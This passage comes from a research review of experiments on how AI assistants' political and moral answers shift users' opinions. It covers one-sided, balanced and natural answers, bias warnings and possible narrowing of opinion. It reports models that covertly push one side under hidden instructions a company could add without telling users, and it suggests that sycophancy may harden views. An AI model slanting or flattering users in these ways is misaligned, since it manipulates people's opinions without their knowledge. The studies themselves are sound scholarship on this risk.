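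Wu and Bodhwani recommend testing models on questions where groups barely differ, because a model that produces a difference there is relying on the group label. They also suggest rewording the prompt to see whether the result holds. Training on each group's real answers should help, since it penalises a model for giving too little probability to the views of people who disagree with most of their group.

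Even accurate group figures are a poor guide to an individual's views. If an assistant answered Russian users by drawing from the Russian survey responses, it would tell about three in ten of them that sex outside marriage is unacceptable, whatever they believed. Wu and Bodhwani consider demographic labels most defensible for defining a reference population and checking how well a model represents it, and they caution against assuming that everyone with the same label shares a view.

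## What each kind of answer does to the people who read it

Much of the argument over the three designs depends on claims about how readers respond. Critics of single answers expect people to adopt whatever position the assistant takes, while defenders of range answers expect people to weigh the reasons and decide for themselves. Researchers can test these claims by randomly assigning people to different kinds of answer and comparing their views afterwards.

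### One-sided answers

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk to a version of GPT-3.5 with hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants asked the model about two little-known subjects, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale before and after.

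Democrats who asked the conservative model about a subject that conservatives usually support became more conservative on it than Democrats who asked the neutral model. Their odds of a larger conservative shift were about 2.7 times as high (coefficient 0.98, e^0.98 ≈ 2.7). The liberal model similarly reduced Republicans' support for these subjects. In a second task, participants played a city's mayor, divided money among four services, and revised their budgets after feedback from the model. Democrats with the conservative model cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans with the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

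The neutral model changed opinions too. On subjects that liberals usually support, it moved members of both parties in the liberal direction, and the liberal model moved them no further. Most participants began by asking what the subject was, so even a plain description may shift the views of people who know little about it.

An assistant can also influence people by suggesting words as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided, and the rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue either for or against social media. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The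 favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations, and the critical one shifted it by 0.19 in the other direction. The comparison group had no assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how a balanced one would have affected people's views.

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) used ChatGPT's inconsistency to study how its moral advice affects people. In December 2022 they repeatedly asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it, and they kept three of each. Participants read one answer and then judged one of two dilemmas. In the first, a runaway trolley would kill five people unless it was diverted to a track where it would kill one person. In the second, the only way to stop the trolley was to push a stranger off a bridge.

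People's judgements followed the advice in both dilemmas, and in the bridge case the advice reversed the majority's verdict. 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgements they thought they would have made also depended on which answer they had read. The analysis covers only the 767 of 1,851 participants who correctly identified both the advice and its source afterwards, so less attentive readers may respond differently. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two later studies, with 1,925 people in total, in which ChatGPT's advice had a similar influence to an expert's. The advice did not affect every decision, and decisions based on negative emotions were particularly resistant to it.

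All these studies used early models. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, whose latest version includes Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers asked 1,523 Americans to support or oppose proposals on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. For each proposal, participants either gave their stance straight away or first talked to a model for three minutes. The researchers told some models to argue for one side and another to present both sides. They told the rest only to stay on topic and behave naturally, but had picked these models because they gave especially conservative or liberal answers on that topic in earlier tests.

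The table shows how the one-sided and natural conversations changed the odds that people took the conservative side. The comparison group includes both people who had a balanced conversation and people who had no conversation. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Model's instructions and leaning | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Argue the conservative side | 2.16 |
| Argue the liberal side | 0.65 |
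| Behave naturally, conservative leaning | 0.97 |
| Behave naturally, liberal leaning | 0.99 |

Telling a model to argue for a side moved people 10.6 percentage points further towards it than letting the model behave naturally. The natural conversations had an estimated effect of −0.2 points, and the confidence interval ruled out the smallest effect that Aldahoul and colleagues had set in advance as meaningful.

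This is good evidence that a model's leanings don't automatically pass to its users. The researchers measured those leanings with survey questions and votes on bills, and a model that picks a side when it has to choose may still discuss a subject evenly. The result is less reassuring about assistants that defend only one position, as several did in the *Washington Post*'s audit, because their answers are more like the instructed conversations. Participants could not see the instructions, and a company could add similar ones without telling its users.

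The two political experiments differ on whether party loyalty protects people from a model's influence. Fisher and colleagues found that people followed models that opposed their party, while Aldahoul and colleagues found that people changed their views less when the model argued against their side. The second finding contradicted both the researchers' prediction and their pilot study, so it needs replication.

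### Awareness and warnings

Many users can't recognise a slanted answer, though doing so might protect them from it. In the co-writing experiment, only 10% of people whose views matched the assistant's noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. Among people who disagreed with it, 30% noticed, and more than half called the suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Recognising the slant may not protect people from it either. In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about 54% of the participants who talked to a partisan model correctly said it was biased, but its influence on them was not measurably weaker. Participants who said they knew more about AI than most people seemed somewhat more resistant, although the difference was clear in only one comparison, among Democrats on conservative subjects. The researchers could not assign knowledge of AI at random, so something else about these people may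 explain the difference. In the trolley study, Krügel and colleagues told some readers that the advice came from a chatbot and others that it came from a moral adviser. The advice had almost the same effect on both groups.

A warning before the conversation works better. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans with at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other party's side. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

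| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the mistaken belief (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.20 |
| Milder warning about bias against the reader's party | 0.93 |
| Stronger warning | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% (95% confidence interval: 16% to 40%). It also reduced the share of people who completely reversed their view from 34.4% to 22.1%. In the transcripts, people who had read the warning wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that they did not simply ignore the model.

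This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that recognising bias doesn't help, because the studies measured different things. Fisher and colleagues asked people after the conversation whether the model was biased, so some may have realised it only after changing their minds. Their sample was also small enough that they could have missed a moderate difference. DiGiuseppe and Robison assigned the warnings at random and gave them first, so their result is stronger evidence that suspicion reduces persuasion.

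However, the model's arguments in their experiment were against a belief that most economists think is wrong, so the warning made people more likely to keep that belief. It also made them less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions. General distrust of an assistant can lead people to discount good arguments as well as bad ones, so warnings are a poor substitute for answers that readers can check.

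### Balanced answers and ordinary conversations

In Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment, people who had a balanced conversation took the conservative side about as often as people who had no conversation (odds ratio 1.03, 90% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.27). Of these experiments, this one comes closest to directly testing one-sided answers against balanced ones, and its result supports the claim that presenting both sides leaves the overall balance of opinion roughly unchanged.

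People can change their minds without changing the average. If ten people in a hundred switch from opposing a proposal to supporting it and ten switch the other way, the totals stay the same. The experiment could not detect such changes because participants gave their stance on each proposal only once.

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) measured the opinions of 4,088 Americans before and after they talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. The models had no instructions to take a particular side or to be balanced. Three quarters of the participants discussed a set of policy proposals, and a control group talked about travel. Conversations about policy lasted ten minutes on average, and about 44% of participants said afterwards that the model had changed their views. On a scale from 0 to 10, participants' answers differed from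 their earlier ones by an average of 0.94 on American political questions and 1.30 on questions about AI chatbots. Part of this difference is probably inconsistency, since people rarely give exactly the same answers twice.

To judge whether the influence was desirable, the researchers compared it with four deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, discusses proposals in small groups and questions competing experts. Across proposals, average opinion tended to shift in the same direction after people talked to a model as it did after deliberation. The control group showed no evidence of this relationship. This is some reason to think the models influenced people through information and arguments rather than manipulation, although, as Hewitt and colleagues point out, similar changes can have different causes.

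Hewitt and colleagues' finding that ordinary conversations change opinions is compatible with Aldahoul and colleagues' null result for natural conversations. Aldahoul's team looked for movement towards the position a model had taken in earlier tests, while Hewitt's team counted movement in any direction. Hewitt's team also used longer conversations and a ten-point scale, which can record changes too small to turn support into opposition.

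People may be less likely to reconsider their views after a balanced answer than after one that disagrees with them. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, assigned 83 people to a chatbot that either presented both sides, always opposed their view, or always supported it. Each then discussed the same issue with another person by text. The opposing chatbot changed people's opinions the most but reduced their trust in it. People who had talked to the supportive chatbot used more agreeable language with their human partner.

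Song and colleagues interpret the larger changes as greater openness, but the changes could equally be ordinary persuasion by a one-sided argument. The differences are also uncertain, because there were fewer than thirty people per chatbot on average. An opposing chatbot is also a special case, since it needs the user's opinion in order to argue against it.

Counting changes of opinion misses some of the effects of range answers. Someone who reads both sides of the case on compulsory voting may keep her view but understand her opponents much better. Researchers could measure this by asking readers a week later to write the best argument for the other side, then having people on that side judge it. They could also ask how confident readers are. A range answer that lowers confidence might help a reader who was too sure of her view, but it could be unhelpful to someone who has to decide that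 evening.

### What people say they prefer

Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall (2025) asked Americans to judge the political slant of answers without knowing which model had written them. They collected 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, who compared answers from 24 models on 30 political topics (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). Both Democrats and Republicans thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford's Graduate School of Business reports that users saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions.

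This finding is more convincing because the parties agree. If people tend to overlook slant that matches their own views, as they did in the co-writing experiment, Democrats should have been the least likely to notice a slant towards their party. The researchers also doubt that users were mistaking accurate information for bias, because most of the topics involve trade-offs between values that facts cannot settle.

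Many of an assistant's answers might seem fair individually, yet a user who reads dozens of them might still notice a lean. Aldahoul and colleagues took the opening questions from 1,019 real political conversations with ChatGPT and put them to five newer models. Three AI judges then classified the answers, and 883 conversations received valid judgements from all three. Depending on the model, a majority of the judges rated 64% to 80% of the answers neutral. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for every model. The judges agreed only moderately, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

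When Westwood and colleagues instructed models to be neutral, the answers expressed more ambivalence and people, particularly Republicans, saw less slant in them. The Polarization Research Lab describes this as an increase in user satisfaction, though the more specific result is that Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models in future. In the study by Stray and colleagues, both sides similarly gave balanced answers high approval, but neither result shows that readers were better informed.

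OpenAI's collective-alignment survey had roughly 1,000 participants in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four responses to at least five prompts and explained their rankings. Three of the responses reflected different opinions about the best way to answer, and GPT-4o wrote the fourth. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses by the rules in OpenAI's Model Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time.

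Agreement was high on prompts related to objectivity, but people and the rules diverged most in areas including political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. People may support objectivity in general and still disagree about whether a particular answer on immigration is objective. We can therefore infer little from the overall figure of 80% about the questions where the choice between the three designs matters most. OpenAI also selected the prompts and required participants to read English, so the results may not reflect public opinion in participants' countries.

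Participants in the exercise said which answer they preferred, not which one helped them. OpenAI acknowledges that they judged each case in isolation and that their rankings may miss wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. This matters because several of the experiments found that how much people like a chatbot can differ from how much it influences them. Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot changed the most opinions but lost people's trust. In *DeliberationBench*, participants rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most qualities, including how enjoyable it was, and rated DeepSeek's model highly, but all six models had similar effects on opinion.

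A company that trained its assistant only on reader satisfaction could make answers more pleasant without making readers' opinions better founded. It could even make those opinions worse founded, since readers tend not to notice slant in their own direction. Readers' preferences are better evidence about tone, length and whether people feel respected, which readers can judge for themselves.

### Whether assistants narrow public opinion

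If millions of people hear the same answer, their opinions might become more alike. Suppose each person's opinion x moves a fraction λ of the way towards an assistant's position a, so that the new opinion is x + λ(a − x). The standard deviation of opinion is then 1 − λ times what it was. If it was 3 on a ten-point scale, a λ of 4% would reduce it by 0.12. If an assistant instead moved everyone one point in the same direction, the average would change but the spread would not, until people reached the end of the scale. Researchers therefore have to measure one-sided influence and narrowing separately.

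Hewitt and colleagues measured the spread of opinions directly and found no narrowing. The standard deviation rose by 0.11 on the American political questions and by 0.10 on the questions about AI chatbots, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the original deliberative polls. The rise was statistically significant, but it did not differ significantly from the change among people who talked about travel (p = 0.07). Talking to a model also left the gap between Democrats and Republicans almost unchanged, while deliberation had reduced it by 0.31 points.

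Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might explain the difference, though they did not test this. Supporters and opponents of compulsory voting may both come away from an agreeable assistant with stronger views, while people in a mixed group have to answer one another. If they are right, this would disappoint anyone who expects assistants to bring people together, but one company's assistant would also affect the public less uniformly than critics fear.

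Opinion could narrow in ways that these scales do not capture. The public might stay divided 60 to 40 on compulsory voting while people on each side increasingly gave the same two reasons and forgot about automatic registration. The co-writing experiment suggests one way this could happen. People who wrote with an opinionated assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts as people who wrote alone. On a real website, those posts would also be read by people who never use an assistant.

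Training could also reinforce a shift in users' moral views. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on the two trolley dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, meaning more favourable to sacrificing one person to save more people. The paper suggests that a model that picks up its users' moral leanings may strengthen them by repeating them as advice. This is plausible, but a change in a model's answers to two dilemmas is not evidence that the public's views have changed.

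None of these experiments provides direct evidence that widespread use of assistants narrows public opinion. Most examined a single session and measured opinions soon afterwards, so they can't show whether the effects accumulate or fade as people talk to friends and read the news. A better test would give some people regular access to an assistant for several months, compare them with people who had none, and record both groups' arguments as well as their positions. It would still miss the influence users have on everyone else. Comparing regions where assistants became popular at different times could capture some of that influence, but the regions would also differ in other ways.

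The experiments also did not test population matching. The trolley study comes closest, because ChatGPT's advice varied between conversations and people adopted whichever position they read. The co-writing results suggest roughly what might happen across many users. If half of a population had used the favourable assistant and half the critical one, the shifts of 0.22 and −0.19 would nearly have cancelled, as defenders of sampling expect. The average would have stayed within about 0.02 standard deviations of where it started, and the spread would have grown by about 2%.
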